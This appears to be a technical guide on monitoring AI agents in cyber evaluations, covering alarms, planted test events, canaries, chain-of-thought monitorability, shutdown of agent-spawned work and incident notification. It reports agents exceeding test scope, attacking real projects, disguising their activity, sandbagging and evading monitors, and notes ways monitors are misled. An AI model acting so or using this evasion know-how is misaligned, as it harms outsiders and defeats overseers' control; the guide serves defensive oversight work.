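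### Block, pause or observe

A monitor that flags an action can block it, pause the run until a person has reviewed it, or let the run continue while recording it in more detail. The choice depends mainly on whether the action could affect anyone outside the test and on the monitor's level of confidence. Blocking is possible only if the monitor checks the action before it takes effect.

Blocking suits actions that a precise rule can recognise and that no legitimate run needs, such as a connection to an unlisted address. Blocking an action by mistake does little damage to the test if the agent can do its task another way. But a blocked agent may look for another route, so several blocked attempts in one run should themselves count as a warning.

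Pausing suits actions that might be legitimate but would be hard to undo. For example, an agent might try to log in with a credential that isn't on the evaluator's list and could belong to the simulation or to a real person. The harness should pause the run before calling a reviewer, and keep it paused if nobody answers. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk.

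Pausing at every alarm would make some tests unworkable. A simple rule is to pause when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm from letting a real one continue, and C is the cost of a pause. After both stages of the illustrative pipeline, p is about one in seven, so a pause is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about seven times its cost. After the first stage alone, the harm would have to be more than 106 times the cost. For a possible attack on a stranger's computer, even 106 is an easy test to pass, but for a harmless breach inside a sealed range it may not be.

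Observation is the right response when the test is meant to study the behaviour and the outer boundary is holding. Lu gives the example of an agent that escapes an inner sandbox but remains in a controlled environment. The evaluator may want to know whether it looks for another way out or recruits another agent. Lu would stop a run that threatens containment, reaches its agreed limits, or can no longer be monitored adequately. The last condition is easy to overlook because a run whose monitor has failed may look uneventful.

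### Several supervisors, or a silent one

Some actions need judgement before the harness carries them out. For these, Lu would use several supervisors, as she suggested for uploads to a shared package service. She calls this pattern diverse supervisors. Each supervisor receives the requested tool call, the agent's task and permissions, and the history of the run. The supervisors can reach their conclusions separately before anyone compares them, so that the first opinion doesn't influence the rest. Fixed controls outside the agent's reach then allow, block or pause the action.

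If three AI supervisors each cost one cent per action, assessing all 200,000 actions would cost $6,000 a day. Assessing only the riskiest 1% would reduce that to $60, but the evaluator would then depend on whatever selects the 1%. The agent also has to wait for each decision. When a person decides, Lu wants them to receive an explanation of the possible consequences, along with the evidence, assumptions, uncertainties and disagreements, which takes longer to prepare and read than a single risk score. Lu would not wait for the supervisors to agree before stopping anything that could affect real systems or people outside the test.

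Her other pattern, silent monitoring, keeps the monitor's findings away from the agent. The monitor receives records of actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It reports its findings to the evaluators and can trigger a shutdown when the run meets a stopping condition. It doesn't question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or save anything where the agent could read it.

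The reason for the silence is that an agent may hide a behaviour instead of giving it up if it learns what the monitor flags. Anthropic has some evidence for this from the monitoring it uses in training. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic had a model repeatedly rewrite known examples of cheating, and showed it the monitor's reasoning between attempts. About 40% of the examples ended up below the severity level the monitor was meant to flag. Anthropic considers the experiment unrealistically adversarial, and concluded that its monitoring withstood single attempts at disguise. AISI's July case is less controlled but more realistic. AISI says the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after somebody publicly challenged its code.

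Withholding the findings from the agent also has drawbacks. They don't correct its behaviour, so it may continue behaving badly for longer. Keeping fuller records and flagging more uncertain events takes extra computing, storage and staff time. The agent may still work out that it is being monitored, and Lu says the controls must remain effective if it does.

The two patterns conflict to some extent, because blocking an agent's action gives it information. An evaluator can reduce the conflict by keeping the visible response plain. If the gateway returns the same error for every refused connection, the agent learns that the network is closed, which should already be in the prompt, but not which earlier action triggered the monitor.

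### Live monitoring and later searches

In the UK case, general security monitoring raised a live alert three days into the activity. The alert allowed AISI to stop the runs quickly, but at first it led staff to only one agent's malicious code. Over the following hours and days, they found the rest by reviewing the full set of runs with automated transcript scanning and expert reading.

The alert depended partly on luck, because the agent set it off by using an anonymity network to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If it hadn't needed to, its traffic would have looked much more like ordinary GitHub use, and the activity might have continued beyond the third day. Scanning transcripts during the runs could have found the invented identities without relying on unusual traffic. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

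Live monitoring has to work with incomplete evidence. When an agent registers an account, a live monitor can't determine whether the agent will use it to download a manual or to impersonate someone. A later search also covers what happened next, so it should produce fewer errors about the same event. It can also use information that nobody had during the run. Once AISI knew that agents had left material for one another, for example, it could look for other runs that had used the same accounts. AISI is also auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

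If an evaluator only searches runs afterwards, outsiders stay exposed until the search begins, which took months in Anthropic's case. Live monitoring misses whatever its designers did not anticipate. The two work best together when the evaluator writes a rule or scanner for each new kind of misbehaviour a search finds, and adds it to the live monitoring for the next batch.

A middle course is to scan transcripts every few minutes while the runs continue. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 50 actions between scans ten minutes apart. Such scans are too slow to prevent the first harmful action, so the gateway still has to do that, but they could have shortened AISI's three days to minutes.

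### Tools for reading transcripts

Most of the published tools are better suited to searching transcripts after a run than to monitoring it live. Inspect Scout, a free library that works with AISI's Inspect, runs scanners over large collections of transcripts. A scanner can search for particular words or ask a language model to classify the text. Dubois and colleagues tried a word search first when models scored unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. They suspected that the models were refusing parts of the work and searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways, so the researchers built a scanner that used a language model instead.

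A search for out-of-scope behaviour would have the same problem, since an agent can attack a real website without writing any of the listed keywords. Keyword searches are still worth running because they are almost free. The guide suggests running several methods in parallel and reading the transcripts where they disagree. It also recommends looking at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

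Docent, another tool, lets a person explore transcripts interactively with a language model's help. That suits an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for. Transect is more structured. The evaluator defines categories of behaviour for a family of tests, and the tool labels each step and places it on a timeline beside sub-agent launches, messages from people and the amount of text generated. Every label links to its place in the transcript. Pilditch and colleagues designed it this way partly because model-assisted analysis involves so many choices, such as the model, its instructions and the unit of analysis, that two careful teams could reach different findings from the same transcripts.

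Their results illustrate how little a reliability figure can prove. The research project generated almost 13 million tokens, and the main agent produced 580 outputs. A language model classified each output by research activity five times, and gave 474 of them (82%) the same label every time. The researchers stress that this measures the model's consistency, and that checking its accuracy would require a comparison with something like independent human labels. The classifier was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that was under examination, so any tendency to favour its own work could have affected all five labels equally.

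The scanner also gave each output only one main label. If an output was mostly debugging but also included contact with a stranger, the scanner might have labelled it only as debugging. A scanner meant to catch out-of-scope actions should therefore check for each kind of misbehaviour separately, even though this requires more calls to the model.

Published evidence of accuracy is thin, and most of it concerns developers' monitoring of their own agents. Charnock and colleagues collect several figures:

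- In a METR study, monitors that could read an agent's reasoning caught 80% of the behaviour they were looking for on average, compared with 52% for monitors that couldn't.
- Anthropic tested the monitoring it uses during training on known ways of cheating, and reliably detected about 90% of them.
- Anthropic has also reported catch rates above 80% for monitoring its agents.

The first figure is a good argument for giving monitors the reasoning where it is available, even though it can be incomplete or misleading. The Anthropic figures are the company's own, and the 90% applies to kinds of cheating it already knew about, while evaluators worry more about kinds nobody has seen yet.

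*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) helps with choosing what to scan for. It identifies test faults that transcripts can help reveal, such as a scorer that accepts a list of every possible answer, or an environment that gives the agent access to the correct answer. A transcript can show an agent exploiting such a fault, but if no agent has done so yet, the evaluator has to find it by inspecting the environment.

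The choice of judging model can change the findings too. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that checks whether a model's final answer follows from its written reasoning. Its developers tried three judging models and found that the choice "proved consequential". They used one judge for every model they examined so that the results were on the same scale. This makes comparisons fairer, but that judge's blind spots affect every result.

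Dubois and colleagues recommend using recent, capable models as judges and revalidating the whole scanner whenever the model changes. New models arrive every few months, so evaluators have to decide each time whether a better judge is worth labelling another sample by hand, or whether to keep an older one whose errors are familiar.

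## How can an evaluator know that the monitoring works?

When a batch of runs ends without an alarm, either no agent went out of scope or the monitor missed it. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one agent will go out of scope, and the monitor has a 95% chance of catching this, a batch with no alarms lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 5%. If the monitor has only a 50% chance of catching it, the estimate falls to about 33%, and if nobody has connected the monitor to the runs, it stays at 50%. The evaluator can't tell from the lack of alarms which of these monitors they have.

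Some monitors have large gaps. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR examined Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found whole categories of agent activity that never reached a monitor. Anyone judging those agents by their alarms would have thought they behaved perfectly. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its alignment tests in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. To learn more, the evaluator has to test the monitor with behaviour it should flag.

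### Planted events and the 3/n rule

A planted event is a harmless imitation of misbehaviour. In the range with the package mirror, a script could take the agent's place and try to write to the mirror, or submit the right string without doing the required steps. The script should act from inside the sandbox, so that its activity goes through the same harness, gateway and logs as an agent's. Pasting a transcript into the monitor tests whether the monitor recognises misbehaviour, but would not have exposed the gaps METR found. The evaluator should also include events that the monitor should not flag, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every planted event.

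A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. If a monitor misses a fraction m of such events, its chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the monitor catches all 30 test events, the bound is about 10%, so it may still miss one event in ten. The table gives exact bounds, including for tests in which the monitor missed one or two events.

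| Planted events | None missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The formula assumes that the events are independent. If an evaluator writes three scripts and makes ten slight variations of each, the monitor will probably catch or miss all ten variations of a script together. The evaluator then has closer to three results than 30, and the bound is about 63%. Spreading 30 events over the eight kinds of misbehaviour in the catalogue leaves about four events of each kind, so the bound for any single kind is 53%, even if the monitor caught everything. It makes sense to plant the most events for the most severe threats.

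### Why real events may be harder to catch

The people who write planted events often know what the monitor looks for, and they can only plant misbehaviour they have thought of. Their events also tend to be short and obvious. A real agent may drift out of scope over several hours of legitimate work, giving a plausible reason for each step, and it may try to avoid notice.

The 3/n rule does not account for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody planted. Suppose a monitor catches all 100 planted events, but 30% of real misbehaviour is of a kind that nobody planted. The rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the miss rate for the other 70%, but the monitor might miss all of the unplanted kind. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.7 × 3% + 30%, or about 32%.

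An evaluator can reduce the difference by asking someone who didn't build the monitor to write the events, and by placing those events in the middle of long, ordinary runs. It also helps to keep some events secret from the monitor's developers, who might otherwise adjust the monitor until it passes.

An evaluator can test the monitor on real events from past incidents. National Law Review reports that the US agencies suggest replaying an incident to verify that strengthened controls would have caught it. The evaluator feeds the stored records to the monitor in their original order, including the uneventful hours, and notes when the first alarm goes off. In AISI's case, an alarm in the first hour would have saved almost three days.

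Replays have limits too. Few incidents have full records, and a monitor's designers usually know about the famous ones. A monitor that has learned to recognise particular account names will pass the replay and may miss the next incident, so the evaluator should change such details before running the replay. A replay also can't show how an agent would respond if the monitor blocked an action, because the recorded agent continues unchanged when a live one might try something else.

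### Where to put canaries

CISA published its first detailed guidance on decoys on 16 September 2026. The guidance is for ordinary networks, but it assumes that an intruder will eventually get inside, so it suits an evaluation, where the evaluator puts the agent inside on purpose. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*, CISA distinguishes honeytokens, such as fake files and credentials, from honeypots, which are whole fake systems. CISA considers honeytokens simpler, so they are a good place for evaluators to start. MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys* adds that fake email addresses and URLs can serve as honeytokens.

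Alarms from decoys are seldom false because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one. The think tank FDD (2021) illustrates this with two alerts. The first is about unusual activity on the account of Smith, an authorised user, and defenders have to work out whether it matters. The second is about a decoy account for an invented user, Jones, so defenders can respond immediately.

Canaries are harder to use in a cyber range because the agent is supposed to explore it. A fake password file on a simulated employee's desktop would set off an alarm in many runs where the agent had done nothing wrong. Canaries should go where the task gives the agent no reason to be, such as the scorer's machine, the host computer or the mirror's administrator account.

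Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*, lists four properties that CISA looks for in a decoy alarm: it reflects a known threat, it is distinct from normal behaviour, existing monitoring can detect it, and staff have a clear procedure for responding. A fake answer file on the scorer's machine has these properties if the machine logs every file access and the stopping rules cover the alarm.

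According to ExecutiveGov, CISA also recommends placing decoys near resources that an intruder might value. If one of a machine's 1,000 files is a canary, an agent that opens 20 files at random has only a 2% chance of opening it. Even with 50 canaries among the 1,000 files, the agent's chance of opening at least one would be only about 64%. One convincing canary beside the real answers would probably work better, because an agent that gets that far is likely to be looking for answers. The evaluator should keep the list of canaries outside the environment so the agent can't find it.

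Even canaries produce some false alarms, because backup programs and virus scanners may open every file on a machine. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox in one run in 10,000 and touches a canary in half of those runs. A backup program that touched the canary once in 20,000 runs would make half the alarms false. Running the environment without an agent for a few days should reveal the most frequent causes.

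A canary also has to suit the adversary. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm Sysdig planted text in a vulnerable system, telling any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker Sysdig tracked did so, while a human attacker recognised the bait. However, models are becoming less likely to follow such instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. A canary that only records contact doesn't rely on the agent following instructions, and it doesn't add any that could affect the test result.

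### Turning the monitor off on purpose

The evaluator also needs to know what happens when a monitor fails. During a harmless practice run, staff can stop the monitoring model or cut off its logs, then time how long the harness takes to pause the runs. If the stopping rules allow 30 seconds and the pause takes ten minutes, staff have found a fault that planted events would not have exposed.

Some failures are less obvious than a crash. For example, a monitoring model may refuse to read a transcript, and the harness around it may record the refusal as "no problem found". Staff should simulate this as well, and check that the harness treats a missing or unusable answer as a fault.

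A monitor can also fall behind. If agents take ten actions a second and the monitor can check only eight, it will have a backlog of 86,400 actions after 12 hours. An action taken then would wait three hours for review, although the monitor would appear to be working normally. Planting one harmless event every ten minutes would reveal the growing delay.

### Red-teaming the monitor

People and AI agents can adapt when a monitor catches them, whereas scripts repeat the same moves. The US agencies recommend that operators use both people and AI agents to red-team their monitors. However, The Vanguard USA quotes the agencies as limiting red-teaming by AI systems to cases where out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems".

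Evaluators should set a stricter limit. A small company's database may not count as a critical system, but an agent that broke into it would still harm its owner. An agent told to misbehave unnoticed is also unusually dangerous, because it may defeat the monitor it is attacking. The precautions Anthropic wants for escape tests, such as close supervision and no internet access, apply here too. Staff should also use fake credentials and a second monitor that the red team is not attacking.

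People are better than AI agents at finding organisational weaknesses, such as a night shift that closes alerts without reading them. AI agents can make far more attempts, and OpenAI says it is investing in using its models to test its security boundaries continuously against simulated attacks. The transcripts of a successful exercise show how to evade the monitor, so the evaluator should keep them away from later agents and out of training data.

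### Monitors that are AI models

Planted events can also show whether a second AI monitor catches what the first one misses. Suppose an evaluator gives two monitors the same 100 planted events, and each misses ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one event should get past both. If seven events get past both, adding the second monitor has reduced the miss rate only from 10% to 7%.

The US agencies prefer a second monitor from a different model family for checking incident facts. That monitor may still make the same mistakes as the first, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. The evaluator should therefore count the events that both monitors in each possible pair miss. If the best monitor misses five events, a second monitor that misses 15, including only one of those five, is more useful than one that misses five, including four of the same events.

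The agent's words can also influence a monitor that reads them. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found simple ways to mislead Anthropic's monitors reliably, even when it had warned them what to expect. The agencies advise operators to assume that the output they monitor may contain attacks on the monitor. An agent may also mislead a monitor unintentionally, for example by sincerely but wrongly explaining that its target is a simulation.

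To measure how much an agent's comments influence the monitor, the evaluator can show the monitor each planted event twice, once with the comments and once with only the commands and results. If the monitor is more lenient when it sees the comments, they are affecting its judgement. The evaluator can't remove this influence completely but can limit the damage. The monitor should have no tools or credentials that an agent could exploit through it, and it should be able to raise alarms but not cancel those from other monitors.

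### How far can written reasoning be relied on?

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, can show a monitor what the model is planning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

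OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability in non-adversarial tests, which did nothing to change what the model revealed to monitors, and in adversarial tests, which pushed it to evade them. In the adversarial tests, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

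The decrease may extend beyond adversarial tests, since the system card also reports it for OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for Sol across most output lengths. Even a model that isn't trying to hide anything may therefore reveal less than its predecessor did.

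OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The company suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write out its plan for harder ones. However, Charnock and colleagues note that Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, so it could do more tasks without revealing a plan.

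Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and its other tests support that view. But the number of flags would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%. Unless OpenAI knows what share of each model's misbehaviour the monitoring caught, it can't tell how much of the drop in flags comes from better behaviour.

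Reading the agent's reasoning is still worthwhile, since it helped monitors catch considerably more in METR's study. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI credits this monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra models also alerts people who can stop the work. An explicit plan to leave the test's scope is valuable evidence, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved well.

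A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called monitoring of written reasoning valuable but "fragile". Training is one thing that can weaken it. Charnock and colleagues report that a technical error led Anthropic to base rewards partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such rewards may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. An evaluator should ask the developer whether the checkpoint under test was trained this way.

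New designs may also reduce what models write down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which can do more of their computation before producing each piece of text. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

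Evaluators can measure how much their monitor depends on a model's written reasoning by running the planted events twice, once with the reasoning visible to the monitor and once with it hidden. If hiding it cuts the catch rate from 95% to 40%, the monitor could be much less effective on the next model, whose reasoning may be less informative. The gateway, the host records and the canaries should be able to catch the most harmful actions without the reasoning. Deliberate underperformance may leave no trace in those records, so evaluators need other evidence of it, such as an unexplained gap between a model's scores on similar tasks.

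### What outside auditors can add

An internal team can run all of these tests, but it may share the assumptions that caused the gaps, and outsiders have little reason to trust its results. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working remotely would probably have missed it.

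Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors with employee-like access examine three aspects of monitoring:

- Coverage: developers don't publish what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor. An auditor can send activity through the live system and see whether it reaches a monitor.
- Accuracy: Anthropic publishes catch rates, and OpenAI says its monitors outperform reports from employees. An auditor can check such claims and test the monitors on events that the developer didn't choose.
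- Escalation: Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the stages where models summarise flagged activity and people review it. It also sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many real cases they then discard. An auditor can follow old alerts to see who read them and how soon.

Auditors can also arrive unannounced, an option the paper discusses. The staff who run a monitor can't surprise themselves with a test, and people may review alerts more carefully when they know a test is under way. An auditor who plants test events without telling the staff gets a better idea of how they normally work.

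An audit can go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would be expensive, and few organisations are qualified to do it. In three weeks, METR covered only some of the proposed checks, and its account doesn't mention testing escalation. Auditors who stay long may also start to share the staff's assumptions, so rotating them would help.

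The paper is about developers, but evaluators such as AISI and Irregular also need outside scrutiny of their monitoring, because agents went out of scope during tests they were running in 2026. The US agencies advise having independent auditors assess monitoring and incident detection, and their advice covers organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them. A small contractor may be unable to host an auditor all year, but it could let a customer plant 30 events in a batch without warning the contractor's staff.

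## What should happen when a monitor raises an alarm?

After an alarm, the evaluator has to stop or isolate the run, revoke credentials, look for related runs, preserve evidence, work out what happened outside the test, tell the people affected, report to the authorities and investigate the cause. Stopping comes first because the agent may still be acting. The later steps can overlap. For example, if an agent has copied a company's database, the evaluator should warn the company without waiting to finish searching every other run.

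### Who can stop a run

When OpenAI's on-call staff traced the June alert to ExploitGym, they advised that the run could continue. A good stopping rule would not have let them make that decision. Anyone on duty should be able to stop a run without asking permission, but only the person who approved the test should be able to let it continue.

Ordinary security teams can't always work this way. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which a team detects an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. Disabling it might interrupt an essential service. Stopping a test, by contrast, rarely interrupts anything outsiders depend on. In the sample set-up record, ten runs take place at once, each lasting up to 12 hours, so a mistaken stop wastes at most 120 hours of machine time.

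Some conditions should trigger a stop before anyone has looked. Besides monitor outages and tampering, the US agencies want shutdown policies to cover unintended activity and control failures, The Vanguard USA reports. For the range with the package mirror, the automatic rules might be:

| Condition | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Traffic gets past the gateway to an unlisted address | Cut the connection and stop every run |
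| Something touches a canary on the scorer's machine or the host | Stop every run |
| A credential appears at an unknown address | Revoke it and end the run |
| A monitor or log source is silent for 30 seconds | Pause every run it covers; stop them if it is still silent after ten minutes |
| A monitor shows signs of tampering | Stop every run |
| A run reaches its time or token limit | End the run |

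When a monitor goes silent, the evaluator should at first only pause the run, because most outages are probably ordinary faults. The evaluator has to suspend the virtual machines as well as the harness, because if the harness merely stops passing on tool calls, any program the agent has already started will keep running without a monitor.

### Ending the agent can leave its work running

Lu proposes two patterns for this problem. Coordinated shutdown stops everything an agent has started, and an independent verifier then checks that everything has stopped. The details of the following example are invented.

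In run 88, the agent starts a background program on a simulated workstation at 14:00. The program tries one password after another on a server in the range. At 14:05 the agent schedules a task on the same workstation to log in as the junior employee at 15:00 and collect whatever the program has found. At 14:20 a canary on the scorer's machine raises an alarm, and the harness stops calling the model.

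That stops the agent, but the password program keeps running, and the scheduled task will still start at 15:00. Deleting the agent's own virtual machine would affect neither, because both are on the workstation.

The shutdown controller, the software that carries out the stop, can end this work only if it has a record of it. Lu wants the environment to record all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The agents must not be able to alter these records or the controller.

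| Record | Entry for run 88 | Controller's action | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Password program on the workstation, started 14:00 | Ends it | The host computer's view of the workstation no longer shows it |
| Schedules | Collection task on the workstation, due 15:00 | Deletes it | No tasks are pending, and nothing starts at 15:00 |
| Permissions | Employee's login; model key | Revokes both | A test login and a test call to the model both fail |
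| Delegated work | One helper agent, started 14:10 | Ends it and anything it started | The model's server receives no more calls from it |
| Saved state | Notes in a folder on the range | Locks the folder | No other program or agent has acted on the notes |

The order of these actions can matter. Lu points out that a program could be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the controller has to disable that task before ending the agent. The delay is a problem if the agent is attacking a real company. The evaluator can reduce this problem by cutting the outside connection first, after which the task can damage only the range.

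Another option is to suspend every virtual machine at once. This freezes the program, the schedule and any waiting task, and preserves the machines' memory. However, an overdue task may start as soon as somebody resumes the machines, so investigators should work on copies that have no network connection.

The verifier has to be independent because the controller may wrongly report success. For example, it might record "program ended" after sending the command, even if the program kept running. Lu's verifier gathers its own evidence, which neither the agents nor the controller can change, and records what it checked and what remains unresolved. In an emergency, it does this after the shutdown so that checking never delays the shutdown.

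A successful check confirms only the conditions the verifier examined. If the records for run 88 had omitted a second background program, the controller would have missed it, and so would a verifier working from the same records. The verifier could have found the program by comparing the workstation with the saved image the evaluator built it from.

Incomplete records also make it harder to stop only the affected work, so Lu accepts that a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks, which does little harm on a test range. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop raised the related problem that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services. They wanted containment to follow the agent's permissions instead, which also requires a record of those permissions.

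### AISI's response, step by step

The UK institute's July incident is a useful example because AISI published the order of events. Anthropic gives the date of publication.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Agents begin taking out-of-scope actions |
| Morning of 28 July | Security monitoring flags data leaving through an anonymity network |
| Within minutes | The evaluation team starts reviewing the agent's activity and finds malicious code proposed to a real project |
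| Within an hour of the alert | AISI declares a security incident, stops related evaluations, disables internal access to its most capable models, ends all runs and isolates the machines |
| Following hours and days | Staff review all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading |
| Before publication | AISI notifies GitHub and works with it to remove what the agent left behind and notify the users it had contacted |
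| 4 August | AISI publishes its report |

Other evaluators could easily forget to disable access to the models. Ending the 122 runs would not have affected another AISI team running the same models for a different test. The US agencies recommend the same precaution. National Law Review reports that they want operators to shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and check whether those agents were involved or escaped their controls in a similar way.

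AISI could end its runs, but it could not undo what the agent had done on GitHub. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub suspended the account the agent had created. Lu warns that a shutdown stops only activity that the evaluator still controls.

The activity ran for three days before the alert, and AISI took another hour to shut it down. An instant shutdown would have shortened the activity by less than 2%. Evaluators should practise fast shutdowns, but AISI had much more to gain from noticing the activity sooner.

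### Saving evidence and finding related runs

Some urgent steps destroy evidence. Ending a program clears its memory, rebuilding a machine erases its disk, and removing malicious code from a public site removes the best record of it. Single-use machines may also delete themselves on schedule. After stopping the runs, responders should therefore first switch off automatic deletion, then copy the machines and any public pages the agent created or changed.

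The US agencies want operators to preserve sandbox and network logs, along with the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints and the environment as far as an investigation needs them. An outside evaluator usually doesn't hold the weights, so it has to ask the developer to keep the exact checkpoint. Without that checkpoint, nobody can later run the same model in the same situation to see whether it behaves that way again.

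The search for related runs should start with the files, accounts and destinations in the affected run, and then widen. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, including those of the January incident, and the company noticed them only while assembling material to share with METR. In its wider search, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

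The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but the test was small. By the exact formula behind the 3/n rule, finding four out of four is compatible with missing up to about 53% of such incidents. The evidence is weaker still because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

Investigators also have to look outside the environment. The executive writing in TechRadar advises affected organisations to search for published packages, changes to code repositories, new app permissions and notes left for other agents. An evaluator can start this search with its own gateway log and list of accounts. It should then ask the services involved for their records, because it can't see what happened to a malicious package after someone downloaded it.

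### Telling the people affected

Telling victims early can stop further harm. An evaluator can revoke the credentials it issued, but if an agent has stolen a customer's password, only the customer or the service that issued it can cancel it. The executive notes that the US agencies tell operators to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". A stolen credential outside that control may still work until the victim hears about the theft.

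The agencies advise notifying outside parties even if they were not the agent's final target, such as the organisations whose accounts OpenAI's agents used in July. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with those parties' response teams.

The first notice can be short. It should give the times, the addresses and accounts involved, what the agent is known to have accessed, which credentials to cancel, which logs to save, and the name of someone who can answer questions. The evaluator should send it once an effect outside the test environment looks probable, and correct it later if necessary. If the evaluator waits for a complete account, the victim's logs may expire first.

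The complaint that outsiders are poorly served has merit. The executive offers ten recommendations for potential victims, such as ensuring that AI companies can find them and putting notification terms into contracts with every supplier of agents. Those terms would help customers, but a company that an agent attacks by mistake may have no contract with the evaluator, the developer or anyone else involved. The SANS Institute asks organisations whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. The evaluator should still carry most of the burden, because it knows who tested what, and the victim may not know that a test took place.

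Contracts are more useful between the organisations that run a test. If a contractor discovers the breach, for example, the developer should not be able to stop the victim from being warned promptly. National Law Review recommends reviewing terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity before an incident.

Notifying victims may no longer be voluntary in the United States. On 9 October 2026, a week before the agencies published their guide, Trump administration officials said they were requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. Ghaffary reports the requirement in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* but mentions no deadline or penalty.

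### How long detection and notification took

The executive gives three figures, each measuring a different interval, to show how slowly companies respond: 72 days for Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police, 84 days for OpenAI's notice to Australia, and about four months for a breach by Google's Gemini.

The police statement, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), supports the first figure. It dates the tip to 18 July, Anthropic's discovery to 28 September and its notice to the police to 7 October. The 72 days cover the time until discovery, and Anthropic notified the police nine days later, 81 days after the tip. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay far more than faster notification, although nine days is still a long time to take to send a warning. The harm was small because the tip was caught as spam and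 never reached homicide investigators, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The Australian figure runs from the breach to OpenAI's notice, so it includes both the time OpenAI took to find the breach and the time it took to tell anyone. The Google figure runs from a breach in May to Google's confirmation of it, and doesn't show when Google first suspected a breach or told the three companies. Both figures come from the executive's article, which gives no exact dates or sources for them, so they are less reliable than the Philadelphia figure.

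| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | First out-of-scope action | Alert | 3 days |
| AISI | Alert | Publication, after notifying GitHub | 7 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents get online in July | OpenAI recognises the attack | 12 days |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia | False tip | Discovery | 72 days |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia | Discovery | Notice to police | 9 days |
| OpenAI and Australia | Breach | Notice | 84 days, according to TechRadar |
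| Google | Breach | Confirmation | About four months, according to TechRadar |

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports.

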